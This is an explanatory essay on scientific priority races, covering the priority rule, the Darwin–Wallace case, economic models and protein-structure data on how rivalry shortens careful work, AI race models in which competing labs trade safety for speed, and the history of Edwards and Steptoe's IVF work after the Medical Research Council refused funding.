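# When scientific priority races ended in coordination rather than corner-cutting

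## What a priority race is and what restraint in one looks like

A priority race is a contest in which two or more teams pursue the same scientific result at the same time, each wanting to be first. Such races are common in the history of science. Newton and Leibniz fought over who had invented calculus, and in the 1980s Robert Gallo and Luc Montagnier fought over the discovery of HIV until the American and French governments stepped in. When the work could injure a patient, a child or the public, the wish to be first conflicts with the wish to be careful. Rival scientists in that position have sometimes skipped safety steps and sometimes accepted a common limit that slowed all of them down.

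Six races since the late 1960s include examples of both. Scientists competed to produce the first baby by in vitro fertilisation (IVF, fertilising an egg outside the body), to read the human genome, to exploit recombinant DNA (DNA spliced together from different organisms), to find out whether bird flu could spread between mammals, to edit the genes of human embryos, and to release a COVID-19 vaccine. Frontier AI labs, the companies developing the most capable general-purpose AI models, now face a similar choice.

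### The priority rule

Scientists race because of the priority rule, a custom that gives credit for a discovery to whoever makes it public first. The sociologist Robert K. Merton gave the classic account of it in a 1957 paper, *Priorities in Scientific Discovery*. He began with the large number of quarrels over priority, many of them among the greatest scientists. He did not think vanity explained them, because friends and countrymen with nothing to gain often did the fighting while the discoverers stayed out of it. Merton attributed the quarrels to the way science is organised. An inventor can patent a machine and charge for its use, but a scientist who publishes a finding gives it away and keeps only one thing that resembles property, which Merton described as "recognition by others of the scientist's distinctive part" in the result. Because science prizes originality, someone who independently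 finds the same thing a month later gets much less recognition. The rule also gives scientists a reason to publish, since an unpublished finding earns no credit.

Charles Darwin faced losing priority in June 1858. He had worked on natural selection for some twenty years without publishing the theory when he received an essay setting out the same idea from Alfred Russel Wallace, a naturalist collecting specimens in the Malay Archipelago. "All my originality, whatever it may amount to, will be smashed," Darwin wrote to the geologist Charles Lyell on 18 June. He added that his planned book would lose none of its value, because the labour lay in applying the theory. Only his credit for the idea was at risk. On 25 June he asked Lyell whether he could still honourably publish at all, and said he would "far rather burn my whole book" than have anyone think he had behaved badly.

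Lyell and the botanist Joseph Hooker arranged for the Linnean Society of London to hear papers by Darwin and Wallace on 1 July. They acted as something like brokers, third parties whom the rivals trust to arrange terms between them. But they were Darwin's friends, and nobody asked Wallace, who was half a world away. After two decades of delay, Darwin then finished *On the Origin of Species* in little more than a year. According to *Alfred Russel Wallace's legacy*, Wallace lacked Darwin's social standing and never complained about priority. In 1889 he called his own book on evolution *Darwinism*.

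The penalty for coming second varies widely. Scientists say they have been scooped when a rival working on the same result publishes first. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, the economists Hill and Stein (2025) studied biologists who work out the shapes of proteins and found that scooped papers drew 21 percent fewer citations. Others have fared much worse. In October 1978, ten weeks after Louise Brown, the first IVF baby, was born in England, a team in Kolkata led by Subhas Mukherjee reported a second. According to *Dr. Subhas Mukhopadhyay (1931-1981)*, a government committee with no IVF specialist rejected his work, and the authorities moved him from post to post and kept him from continuing. Disbelief probably hurt him more than coming second did. Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council (NHMRC) counts a girl born in Melbourne in 1980 as the world's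 third IVF baby, which leaves out the child in Kolkata, since Edwards and Steptoe's team in England had delivered two by then.

### Two kinds of corner

A team that fears being scooped can save time by cutting corners, which here means skipping or shortening a check that the team or its peers would otherwise think necessary. Teams and their peers do not always agree on what is necessary. In 1971 the physiologist Robert Edwards and the gynaecologist Patrick Steptoe, whose work later led to Louise Brown's birth, asked Britain's Medical Research Council for long-term support. The Council refused, partly because its advisers feared fatal abnormalities and wanted experiments on primates first, according to *Why the Medical Research Council refused Robert Edwards and Patrick Steptoe support* (2010). Edwards and Steptoe continued with private money. They were skipping a check by the Council's standard,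 though apparently not by their own. The refusal also does not show that they went ahead because of a rival, since people sometimes leave out tests from conviction or for lack of money.

Some teams cut corners on quality, publishing a result that is less complete or less reliable than a few more months of work would have made it. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, found that biologists finished the most sought-after protein structures faster but did them worse, and that other researchers later spent money on new experiments to improve them. In a policy brief for the Stanford institute SIEPR, also titled *Race to the bottom*, they quote the neuroscientist Eve Marder on colleagues who rushed a study into print "before doing all the necessary controls" because they were afraid of being scooped. The harm falls mostly within science, on the people who build on the result or have to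 repeat it and on their funders. They can usually correct the fault with more work and money.

Cutting corners on safety is different because the harm falls on people outside the race, such as patients who undergo a procedure before anyone has tested it properly, children not yet conceived, or members of the public who have never heard of the laboratory. A scientist who hurries to secure credit puts mostly other people at risk, and they will not share that credit. A better experiment next year cannot undo an injury. Consent complicates this a little, since the women who volunteered for IVF in the 1970s wanted children and had reasons to accept some danger to themselves, but the children could not consent.

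A single shortcut can do both kinds of damage. Ending a vaccine trial too early lowers the quality of the research, because the firm's estimate of how well the vaccine works will be unreliable. Millions of healthy people may then take the vaccine based on that estimate.

### Four forms of restraint

Shared restraint is a limit that rivals accept together, by agreement or under a common rule, and that slows each of them down. One team holding back alone does not count. In the early days of recombinant DNA research, the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to put genes from a tumour virus into bacteria, but gave the plan up because of the possible danger. Two years later, scientists elsewhere were asking for the materials to do the same kind of experiment, according to Time's *Doomsday*. "I was really shocked," Berg recalled. His decision had delayed his own work and, as far as anyone could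 tell, done very little for safety.

In July 1974 Berg and his colleagues therefore asked the whole field to stop until an international conference could assess the hazards. This was a **voluntary pause**, or moratorium, which researchers declare for themselves without a law behind it. Many scientists protested, yet every laboratory complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. When every team stops at once, none falls behind. But each team has to believe that the others have stopped, and someone eventually has to decide when to start again.

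Under a **common rule**, work continues within limits that apply to all rivals, including latecomers. Australia's research council published national ethical guidelines on IVF in 1982, by its own account the first in the world, but this was four years after the race for the first baby had ended. Lawmakers in the state of Victoria went further, passing restrictive legislation that cut short Melbourne's run of IVF achievements in 1984 (Johnson, 2019, *A short history of in vitro fertilization (IVF)*). The legislation did not apply to clinics abroad. Other common rules have no enforcer. By 2015 leading scientists had agreed that it would be irresponsible at that stage to proceed with heritable genome editing, which means changing the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that the change passes to later generations. Three years later the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins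 whose genes he had edited.

Rivals can also reach an **agreement on credit**, which changes how the reward is shared but not how the research is done. Lyell and Hooker arranged this for Darwin and Wallace in 1858. Such an agreement arguably counts as restraint because each side gives up the chance to announce alone and must wait for the other, which slows them somewhat. Journals can achieve a weaker version without the rivals negotiating. Several, including eLife, have promised not to penalize a paper because a competitor published the same finding shortly before. SIEPR lists these "scoop protection policies" among the ways to ease some of the pressure of a race.

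The remaining form is a **gate that outsiders control**. A gatekeeper is a body that controls something every rival needs, such as money, a licence, a journal or market approval. The rivals do not have to trust one another or even talk, because a firm gains nothing by skipping a check if the regulator will refuse its product without it. This restraint holds only if the rivals have no way round the gatekeeper. The Medical Research Council kept up its policy on IVF for eight years, but Edwards and Steptoe found another source of money. They used an exit, which means escaping a limit by moving to a country, funder or method that it does not cover. Vaccine makers in 2020 had no exit if they wanted to reach the American market, because they could not sell a dose there without the consent of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

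One form of restraint can grow into another. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines that replaced the 1974 pause with a common rule. Because the NIH also paid for much of the research, it could act as a gatekeeper for the laboratories it funded.

### Six races

| Race | Rivals | Prize | Danger | Who bore it | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IVF, 1968–1980 | Edwards, Steptoe and Jean Purdy; a Melbourne team; others | First IVF baby | Abnormalities; surgical risk | Patients and their children | English birth in 1978, on private money |
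| Human genome, 1998–2001 | Human Genome Project; Celera Genomics | First sequence, and control of the data | Gaps, errors, restricted data | Later researchers | Joint announcement, then simultaneous papers |
| Recombinant DNA, 1973–1976 | Molecular biology laboratories in several countries | First results from a new technique | Escape of altered bacteria | Laboratory staff and the public | Voluntary pause, then guidelines |
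| Bird flu, 2011–2013 | Teams in Rotterdam and Wisconsin | First flu strain of its kind to spread between mammals | Laboratory escape or misuse | The public | Both published; a year-long pause |
| Gene-edited embryos, 2015–2018 | He Jiankui; laboratories that stopped short of pregnancy | First gene-edited babies | Unintended changes to DNA | The children and their descendants | Births, then a prison sentence for He |
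| COVID-19 vaccines, 2020 | Pfizer and BioNTech, Moderna, AstraZeneca and Oxford, others | First approval and early sales | A harmful or useless vaccine | Healthy people who took it | Authorisation after large trials |

Most of these cases contain both haste and restraint. While Edwards and Steptoe pressed on in England, the gynaecologist Landrum Shettles agreed to attempt IVF for a Florida couple in 1973, but his colleagues found out and stopped him. The two bird flu teams paused only after finishing the experiments that caused the alarm. In 2020 vaccine firms ran stages of their trials side by side to save months, then waited for the safety data that the FDA required. Russia approved its own vaccine that August, before its large trial had begun. Nearly all scientists held back with gene-edited embryos, but one went ahead, which defeated the purpose of the others' restraint.

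The genome race differs from the others because its disputes concerned credit, publication and access to data far more than physical danger. It ended in a "dead heat" after two years of bitter competition and weeks of secret talks between the two leaders, Craig Venter of Celera and Francis Collins of the public project, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists Reach Milestone in Mapping of Human Genome*. The White House's *President Clinton Announces the Completion of the First Survey* (2000) credited both teams with "an initial sequencing". NHGRI, the government institute that Collins then headed, has described the occasion as an "agreed-upon shared success". The two sides still had to settle when each would publish and who could use Celera's data, and their haggling delayed the papers until February 2001, according to The Scientist's *Negotiating the Human Genome*. A hasty sequence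 would have had more gaps, but it would not have made anyone ill. The truce is therefore good evidence that bitter rivals can share a win, but much weaker evidence that they would slow down to protect strangers.

The word "race" needs care because people outside the laboratory often supply it. In 1978, British newspapers presented Louise Brown's birth as a British victory over the United States. They did not mention that Edwards had worked in 1965 with Howard and Georgeanna Jones, the couple who later produced the first American IVF baby, according to *‘The men who made the breakthrough’*. Judging by results, the closest competition was probably in Melbourne, where NHMRC dates a nine-day pregnancy to 1973, two years before the English team had any clinical sign of one.

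These six cases are famous, so they are not a random sample. Hill and Stein identified 1,611 races in a single database of protein structures between 1999 and 2017, and hardly anyone outside the field has heard of any of them. The six in the table became known because a baby was born, a president held a ceremony, or scientists frightened the public and one another. They therefore can't show how often a pause holds or a gatekeeper succeeds, but they do show how a particular pause held or a particular gatekeeper failed. It is hard even to guess the direction of the bias, because there was no scandal to record when a team skipped a check and nothing went wrong, and no discovery to record when a scientist dropped a risky experiment after a quiet word from a colleague.

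## How the fear of being second shortens careful work

A scientist with a promising project has to decide when to stop improving it and publish. A few more months would improve the work, but under the priority rule they also give a rival more time to publish first. Economists have modeled many such races but measured very few. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein model the decision and test their model on about 20,000 protein structures.

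### When to stop

In the model, two scientists may be working on the same project, and neither can see how far the other has got. Each chooses the working time m that maximises

exp(−rm) × P × Q(m) × [πa + (1 − π)b]

The first factor discounts the reward at rate r for the time it takes to arrive. P is the project's potential, the credit a perfect version would earn. Q(m) is quality, the fraction of that potential the scientist achieves. It rises towards 1 with working time, quickly at first and then more slowly. The bracket is the share of the credit the scientist can expect, where π is the chance of finishing first, a is the first team's share and b is the second team's. Working longer raises Q and lowers π.

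Without a rival the bracket never changes, and the scientist should stop when Q′(m)/Q(m) = r. At that point another month would improve the work by a smaller percentage than the reward loses through a month's delay. With a possible rival, each scientist's best choice depends on the other's. Hill and Stein solve for the equilibrium, the working time that is best for each scientist if the other chooses it too:

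Q′(m)/Q(m) = r + g(a − b) / [D(2a − g(a − b))]

Here g is the probability that a rival has entered the race, and D is the maximum difference between the two start times, in either direction. The added term is how much the scientist expects to lose by risking second place for a little longer. It grows when a rival is more likely, when second place is worth less, and when the two probably started close together. Because quality improves more slowly as work continues, a larger right-hand side means the scientist stops earlier. If both places earn the same credit, or no rival exists, the term is zero and the scientist stops when a lone scientist would.

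Some invented numbers (not Hill and Stein's) illustrate the size of the effect. Let Q(m) = 1 − exp(−m), so that quality is 0.63 after one year, 0.86 after two and 0.95 after three. Let r be 0.05 a year, and let start times differ by at most a year either way. The left-hand side is then 1/(exp(m) − 1). A lone team sets this equal to 0.05 and stops after 3.0 years, with quality of 0.95. If a rival is certain and second place earns nothing, the right-hand side rises to 1.05, and both teams stop after eight months, when the work is about half as good as it could be.

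| Situation | Working time | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| No rival | 3.0 years | 0.95 |
| Certain rival; second earns 80% of first's credit | 2.0 years | 0.86 |
| Certain rival, starting up to five years earlier or later; nothing for second | 1.6 years | 0.80 |
| 50% chance of a rival; nothing for second | 1.3 years | 0.72 |
| Certain rival; nothing for second | 0.67 years | 0.49 |

In the last row, neither team gains anything by rushing. Both rush equally, so each still wins half the time, but the winning work is worse. If both agreed to take three years instead, each could expect about 70 percent more credit. That deal would be hard to keep unless each team had some way of holding the other to it, because if one team kept to three years, the other could stop a year early, be sure of winning, and nearly double the credit it could expect under the deal.

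Hill and Stein draw three propositions from the model. More competition shortens the work and lowers its quality, as in the table. Projects with higher potential attract more competition, because scientists spend more trying to get a start on them. So the projects a field considers most important will be the most hurried and the worst done. The haste comes from the rivals these projects attract. P is not in the condition for stopping, so a lone scientist would take as long over a famous problem as over an obscure one. The lone scientist's working time would be better for society, since who finishes first makes no difference to the public.

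### The test on protein structures

To work out a protein's shape, most structural biologists grow it into a crystal, fire X-rays at it, and fit a model of the atoms to the resulting pattern. They can spend extra time growing a better crystal or refining the model. Journals require them to deposit the result in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive whose software scores each structure on how sharp the data are and how well the model fits them. Researchers can't inflate these scores, and few other fields have anything like them. Hill and Stein combined three of the scores into one quality index. To estimate a protein's potential, they predicted how often other papers would cite its structure, using only what a scientist could have known beforehand, such as the organism it came from and how many papers already discussed it.

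They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of potential with proteins at the 10th. The high-potential proteins were about 4 percentage points more likely to be in a priority race, an increase of more than 60 percent on a base of about 6 percent. Scientists finished their structures more than two months faster, counting from the X-ray experiment to the deposit, and the quality of those structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. This can matter in practice because chemists need a sharp picture of a protein to design a drug that fits it. About 35 percent of the structures from ordinary laboratories missed a published sharpness threshold for drug design.

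Important proteins may be harder to work out, so Hill and Stein controlled for the size of the structure, which predicts quality well. Their estimate shrank by only a tenth. They also compared projects led by the same scientist and found worse work on high-potential proteins. In that comparison, the difference in quality was still statistically significant, but the difference in working time no longer was.

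Hill and Stein's better evidence comes from scientists with less reason to race. Structural-genomics groups are consortia, many of them publicly funded, that set out to fill gaps in what is known about protein shapes. They published papers on only 19 percent of the structures they deposited, compared with 83 percent for other laboratories, so being first mattered less to them. On the least promising proteins, both groups' work was about equal in quality. As the proteins' potential rose, the other laboratories worked faster and their quality fell more steeply, while the structural-genomics groups took slightly longer. Hill and Stein attribute the difference to competition, which they estimate lowered the quality of high-potential structures by 0.4 standard deviations and shortened the work by more than four months.

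That is somewhat more than half of the original gap. Among the structural-genomics groups, quality also fell somewhat as potential rose, either because they cared a little about priority too or because promising proteins are harder. Hill and Stein cannot tell which. These groups also deposited their structures more than a year sooner on average, mainly because they seldom wrote a paper to go with them. So speed alone does not spoil the work. The harm seems to come from skipping refinement that the same scientist would have done without a rival.

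Hill and Stein's direct comparison seems to count against this account, because structures that turned out to be in a race were finished sooner but were hardly any worse than those that were not. They attributed this to noise, since the effect should depend on how likely a scientist thought a rival was, and many scientists worry about rivals who do not exist or fail to notice ones who do. Human proteins attract more races than similar proteins from other species, so they used this difference as a proxy for expected competition and found a clear loss of quality. But this method assumes that structures of human proteins differ in quality only because of competition, which is hard to prove.

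Hill and Stein avoided some of these difficulties with a survey experiment in which they decided at random who faced a rival. They asked structural biologists to imagine a project with promising early results, telling some that a competitor was very unlikely and others that one was almost certain. Among the 309 who completed the survey, those without a likely rival expected to take 17 months on average to finish, compared with 11 months for those with one. The second group also planned fewer checks before submitting, but scored only 3.4 percent lower on an index of six checks. The clearest drop was in running additional experiments, while hardly anyone proposed to skimp on reviewing the analysis.

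These scientists expected to save a third of the time while giving up very few checks. Some may have planned to work harder or drop other projects, and some probably did not like to admit what they would leave out. Hill and Stein also put the questions to researchers in nine other fields, including immunology, optics and social psychology. In every field, people expected to finish faster when they had a rival, and in nearly all fields they planned fewer checks. Only about 9 percent of those contacted replied, so the survey is better used to support the protein data than as a measurement in its own right.

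### The bill for doing it again

Later deposits by other scientists eventually close about three quarters of the quality gap that Hill and Stein attribute to racing. But later teams can seldom build on a low-quality structure and usually have to start again with a new crystal, which costs about as much as doing the work properly the first time. The first improvement takes an average of 3.1 years to appear.

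Hill and Stein give two estimates of what this repetition has cost since the archive opened in 1971. Their paper's introduction gives $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion, and the abstract gives $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion. Both ranges run from a count of 18,963 structures that fully improved on an earlier one to a count of 54,816 repeats of any kind. The narrower range assumes a cost of $120,000 per structure, and the wider one assumes $80,000 to $160,000. The upper figures make the argument look stronger because they include repeats that brought no improvement. Even the lowest figure is large for one branch of biology, but Hill and Stein offer the numbers only as an order of magnitude.

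### What losing costs, and what scientists think it costs

How much a scientist should hurry depends on the gap between the credit for finishing first (a) and second (b). Hill and Stein measured that gap in their other study, *Scooped!*, using races in which both teams had deposited a finished structure before either structure became public.

Hill and Stein describe one such race in an earlier draft. Teams at Leiden University and the University of California, Irvine, were working on the same bacterial enzyme bound to its partner protein. Leiden collected its X-ray data seven months before Irvine, but Irvine deposited its structure first, on 27 March 2013, one week ahead of Leiden. The archive released Irvine's structure in June, two months before Leiden's. The two structures were almost identical. Irvine published in *Science* and Leiden in the *Journal of Molecular Biology*, and over the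 next five years Irvine's paper drew about 30 percent more citations.

The loser of a priority race usually keeps much of the credit, although theorists often assume that the winner takes everything. Hill and Stein found that scooped projects were only 2.6 percent less likely to be published, but nearly 20 percent less likely to appear in a top-ten journal. Scooped papers received 21 percent fewer citations, which still left them with 44 percent of the two papers' total. Scooped scientists' later work drew 20 percent fewer citations, and the effect was larger for novices, at 34 percent. Reputation also affected the split, since a little-known laboratory that beat a famous one still received slightly less than half of the citations.

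Scientists believe that losing is much worse than this. Hill and Stein surveyed 822 structural biologists and compared the answers with the archive's records.

| | What scientists expected | What the records show |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a rival publishes first after submission | 27% | 3% |
| Chance of publishing after losing | 67% | 85% |
| Citations lost by coming second | 59% | 21% |

These errors could do a good deal of damage if scientists act on them. In the invented example above, when a rival is certain to exist, both teams would work for 1.9 years and reach a quality of 0.86 if they knew the true loss was 21 percent. If both believed it was 59 percent, they would stop after 1.1 years at 0.68. Some of the pessimism may be reasonable, because the measured penalty applies to teams that had already finished. Teams that lose earlier have a harder time, because top journals rarely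 if ever accept a paper that a rival scooped before submission. Such teams took 1.4 years longer to deposit than teams that lost at the last moment, and many used the time to add structures or to study how the protein works. But Hill and Stein found too much pessimism even when they restricted the records to cases close to the one in the survey.

Crystallographers once had a custom that removed much of the fear of being second. When someone announced that they had grown crystals of a protein, others usually left them alone to work out its structure. Growing the crystal was the uncertain step, so it helped to have several teams trying, and the team that succeeded could then take as long as it needed to finish. Hill and Stein point out that this is close to the best arrangement under their model. Only reputation within a small community enforced the custom. It broke down as the field grew and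 unsolved proteins became scarcer, and structural biologists now keep quiet about what they are working on.

### When a shortcut endangers everyone

The archive provides limited evidence about dangerous research, because a poor protein structure doesn't injure anybody. It doesn't record whether a laboratory contained a virus or tested a treatment on animals first, and none of the six checks in the survey concerned safety. Protein data therefore can't show whether scientists protect such precautions more or less than they protect quality. They might protect them more, out of conscience or because they could go to prison. But a poor structure damages its author's reputation, while an accident may mainly harm strangers, so safety might get less protection than quality.

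There are models of that kind of danger but no comparable measurements. The best-known model is in *Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013). They designed it for teams racing to build the first very powerful AI, and remark that it fits other technology races in which finishing first brings a large advantage. Their important change is that a winner who has neglected safety can cause a disaster that ruins everyone, including the careful teams.

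Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's project then succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

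Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All then choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in a rival's place is worth se to it, which is the difference between s for its own success and s(1 − e) for the rival's. Against this, in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, a disaster is now more likely by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

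s = μ/(en)

or at complete safety, if the formula gives more than 1. The probability of disaster is 1 − s.

Adding teams makes the race more dangerous because a team's carelessness matters only if it wins, and each team is now less likely to win, so it has less reason to be careful. More enmity also makes the race more dangerous, because losing hurts more. Enmity plays the same role here as the gap between first and second credit in Hill and Stein's model, and if either is zero, the haste disappears. A larger μ makes the race safer because ability counts for more relative to shortcuts. When μ is close to zero, every team abandons its precautions.

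### What the rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. The table applies their formulas with μ = 2, so the whole range of ability is worth twice what a team gains by dropping every precaution. Because μ is arbitrary, only the comparisons between the percentages are meaningful.

| Probability of disaster | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
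|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the world is safest when the teams know nothing about capabilities, even their own. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, because shortcuts are its only hope of winning, so the danger comes from races in which every team happens to be weak. When all capabilities are public, a leader far ahead can take full precautions, but one with a rival close behind drops them to stay in front.

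They note two exceptions. If enmity is low and ability counts for little, full public knowledge of the teams' capabilities is safer than private knowledge. If teams know only their own capability and ability counts for a great deal, adding teams reduces the risk because the winner is less likely to be weak. They also note that rivals who hide their progress find it harder to build the trust that an agreement would need.

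The ranking of public and private knowledge also depends on the strong assumption that the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. In a preliminary draft titled *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) let luck affect who wins. They call a race decisive if a small lead in performance greatly improves the chance of winning. In such a race, teams that learn a rival's capability compete less if they are far apart but cut corners if they are close together.

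In a highly decisive race, the second effect is larger and public knowledge is the more dangerous condition, as in the original model. When luck matters more, a shortcut improves a team's chances less, and the first effect is larger. In one of their simulations, with two fairly hostile rivals, the more dangerous condition switched at a moderate level of decisiveness. At that level, a team whose lead equaled a tenth of what it could gain by dropping all its precautions would have about a 65 percent chance of winning. Total ignorance was always at least as safe as either alternative, but it is the least realistic of the three conditions, since a team normally has some idea of what it can do.

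Emery and colleagues also relaxed the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the losers' technology is also dangerous, the race becomes riskier, because losers tend to be the weaker teams, which take more chances, and because every team is tempted to leave safety precautions to the others.

Neither of these models includes time, so a team cannot wait and learn. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), another preliminary draft, allows this. Two states gradually learn more about a risky technology, and in each period they can use it or wait until they understand it better. Whether a close race is more dangerous depends on how hostile the states are. If hostility is moderate, or the laggard is too far behind to have much hope, the laggard holds back, and the risk rises if it catches up. If hostility is high and the laggard is fairly capable, it gambles,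 and the risk falls if it draws level.

Stafford and colleagues also found that making a technology safer can increase the total danger, because a state that feels safer may use a more powerful version sooner. Past a certain level of safety, further improvements do reduce the risk.

In the models from *Racing to the Precipice* and its successor by Emery and colleagues, uninformed teams don't know how strong a rival is, but they do know the correct odds. The protein survey casts doubt on that assumption, because structural biologists overestimated their chance of losing at the last stage by a factor of nine. Accurate odds ought to calm people who overestimate their rivals, and Hill and Stein suggest that better information about how races end might ease the pressure.

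In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller, working on the American atomic bomb, raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Calculations made this look very improbable, but he and some colleagues kept worrying until after the first test in 1945. Emery and colleagues attribute the decision to continue partly to American uncertainty about Germany's progress on its own bomb. They add, citing the former defence analyst Daniel Ellsberg, that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war.

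## Refusing money without stopping the work: IVF

A funder can refuse to pay for an experiment it objects to, but the work stops only if the researchers cannot find money elsewhere. If they can, the funder has slowed them down and given up its say in how they proceed. Britain's Medical Research Council was in this position after it refused to support Robert Edwards and Patrick Steptoe in 1971.

Around 1960 Edwards was working on contraception at the Council's own institute in north London and studying human eggs in the evenings and at weekends. When the director, Sir Charles Harington, heard about this, he banned all work on human IVF there, according to Johnson's *Robert Edwards* (2011). Edwards left in 1962 and moved to Cambridge the next year on a fellowship from the Ford Foundation, an American charity then worried about population growth. In 1968 the foundation endowed a post to cover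 his salary. Steptoe worked for the National Health Service in Oldham, near Manchester. So when the two men applied to the Council, it did not already employ either of them or control the laboratory or the patients.

### Why the Council refused

According to *The politics of human embryo research and the motivation to achieve PGD*, they applied in February 1971 with the aim of treating infertility and eventually helping parents avoid having children with inherited diseases by testing embryos before transfer. By then they could grow a human embryo in the laboratory to the blastocyst stage, about five days after fertilisation, but they had not yet transferred one to a woman.

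The Council was friendly at first. It invited the pair to join its new Clinical Research Centre at Northwick Park Hospital in London, where it would have funded them directly, according to the archival study *Why the Medical Research Council refused Robert Edwards and Patrick Steptoe support*. They declined because they preferred a long-term grant at Cambridge, which meant competing with other applicants and satisfying referees. The Council rejected them within about two months.

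The historians' summary for the Progress Educational Trust, a British charity, also describes the referees' fear of abnormal babies and their wish for primate studies. The referees also thought Cambridge had poor arrangements for looking after patients and considered infertility much less important than overpopulation. One referee was angry that Edwards kept appearing on television, and wrote that he did not think "an ill-informed general public is capable of evaluating the work".

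The low priority of infertility affected how the Council judged safety. Doctors accept some danger in a treatment because the patient may benefit. Few British gynaecologists at the time thought infertility needed treating. Johnson argues that the Council therefore classed the proposal as an experiment on human beings and saw hardly any benefit to set against the risk, while Edwards and Steptoe thought they were developing a treatment. Johnson was one of Edwards's first research students and writes with sympathy for him, but the referees' reports he quotes support this reading. Primate studies alone would probably not have won Edwards and Steptoe the grant, since they would not have resolved the complaints about Cambridge or television.

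The demand for primate experiments was also hard to meet. By the late 1960s, IVF had worked in rabbits and rodents but had failed in nonhuman primates, according to *Species Choice and Model Use*. A few years earlier, Edwards had tried to ripen primate eggs in culture and succeeded with only 10 of 56 from monkeys and 13 of 90 from baboons. Years of work might have produced no baby monkey to examine. Still, no other experiment would have come as close to showing whether IVF harmed human babies.

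Edwards and Steptoe took some animal evidence into account. In their 1969 paper on fertilising human eggs, they warned that rabbit embryos usually died early if the eggs had ripened outside the body. Steptoe then began collecting eggs that had almost finished ripening in the ovary.

### Seven years in Oldham

After the refusal, the two men set up a small laboratory and clinic in Dr Kershaw's, a cottage hospital near Oldham. For seven years, Edwards and Jean Purdy, a nurse who had become his technician, made the 12-hour round trip from Cambridge. Lillian Lincoln Howell, a Californian heiress, gave at least $95,000 between 1969 and 1978. The hospital staff volunteered outside their normal hours, so Steptoe usually operated early in the morning or late at night. In December 1971, about eight months after the Council's decision, the team began transferring embryos to women.

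Elder and Johnson, in *The Oldham Notebooks*, counted what happened between 1969 and 1978 from the surviving records.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Women who took part | At least 282 |
| Cycles in which the team planned to collect eggs | 495 |
| Operations to collect eggs | 457 |
| Operations with a recorded outcome | 436 |
| Operations that yielded eggs | 388 |
| Cycles with a recorded insemination | 331 |
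| Cycles with recorded embryos | At least 167 |
| Attempted transfers | 112 |
| Possible pregnancies detected only by hormone tests | Up to 11 |
| Clinical pregnancies | 5 |
| Healthy births | 2 |

The IVF team performed 228 operations under anaesthetic for every healthy baby born. The first clinical pregnancy, in 1975, was ectopic, meaning the embryo had implanted outside the womb, which can kill the mother. Two other pregnancies ended in miscarriage. Most of the failures probably had little to do with the abnormalities the referees feared. The team gave women hormones to ripen several eggs at once, and came to suspect that these hormones made the womb less able to accept an embryo. Late in 1977 they stopped using the drugs and collected the single egg each woman produced naturally. Lesley Brown became pregnant that November in her only treatment cycle.

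Littleton and Bewley (2019), in *Honouring ‘Patient 38’*, give a different total of three live births but only two children. They do not explain the third birth, and elsewhere they name only two women who had a live birth. Perhaps one of the miscarriages came late enough for the baby to live briefly, which would fit both counts.

### What the women knew

Historians have little evidence of what Steptoe told his patients. Johnson and Elder (2015), in another part of *The Oldham Notebooks*, studied the team's ethical standards using six kinds of evidence, including the two men's writings and the archives of the British Medical Association. The full clinical notes, which might have recorded the conversations, are lost.

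Some of the ovarian tissue Edwards received before the Oldham clinic existed came from Sanford Markham, a gynaecologist at an American air force hospital near London, who sent him tissue from operations in 1968 and perhaps early 1969. Markham told Johnson that the patients had agreed to its use in research but "were not told what the research work involved".

A woman whose eggs were collected in Oldham before December 1971 could not have had a baby as a result, because the team was not yet transferring embryos. Littleton and Bewley describe such women as volunteers for Edwards's laboratory work. Eleven women came back at least five times. One of them, known as Patient 38, had ten operations between October 1969 and July 1978, and her only pregnancy, in 1975, was ectopic. She was clearly determined, but we cannot tell whether she knew in 1969 that the operation could not help her, or later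 understood how poor her chances were.

### How much the rivals mattered

The team's main competitors were in Melbourne, where the gynaecologists Carl Wood and John Leeton had become interested after Edwards's 1969 paper and, by one account, after talking to him. The embryologist Alex Lopata joined them in 1971. NHMRC, the Australian research council, says it funded all three. Britain's refusal to fund the work did not apply in Australia, and the Ford Foundation, which paid Edwards's salary, also gave the Melbourne group a grant in 1975. Johnson describes Australian funders as hostile at first, which is hard to reconcile with NHMRC's list of grants, unless the early ones covered research on ovaries and eggs but not attempts at pregnancy. In 1973 the group reported two short-lived pregnancies, detected through hormones. One lasted nine days, and NHMRC counts it as the world's first by IVF.

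Landrum Shettles attempted IVF in New York the same year, but his department head at Columbia University stopped the attempt, and a long court case followed. The department head could stop the work because it depended on his department's premises, whereas the Medical Research Council could only withhold its own money.

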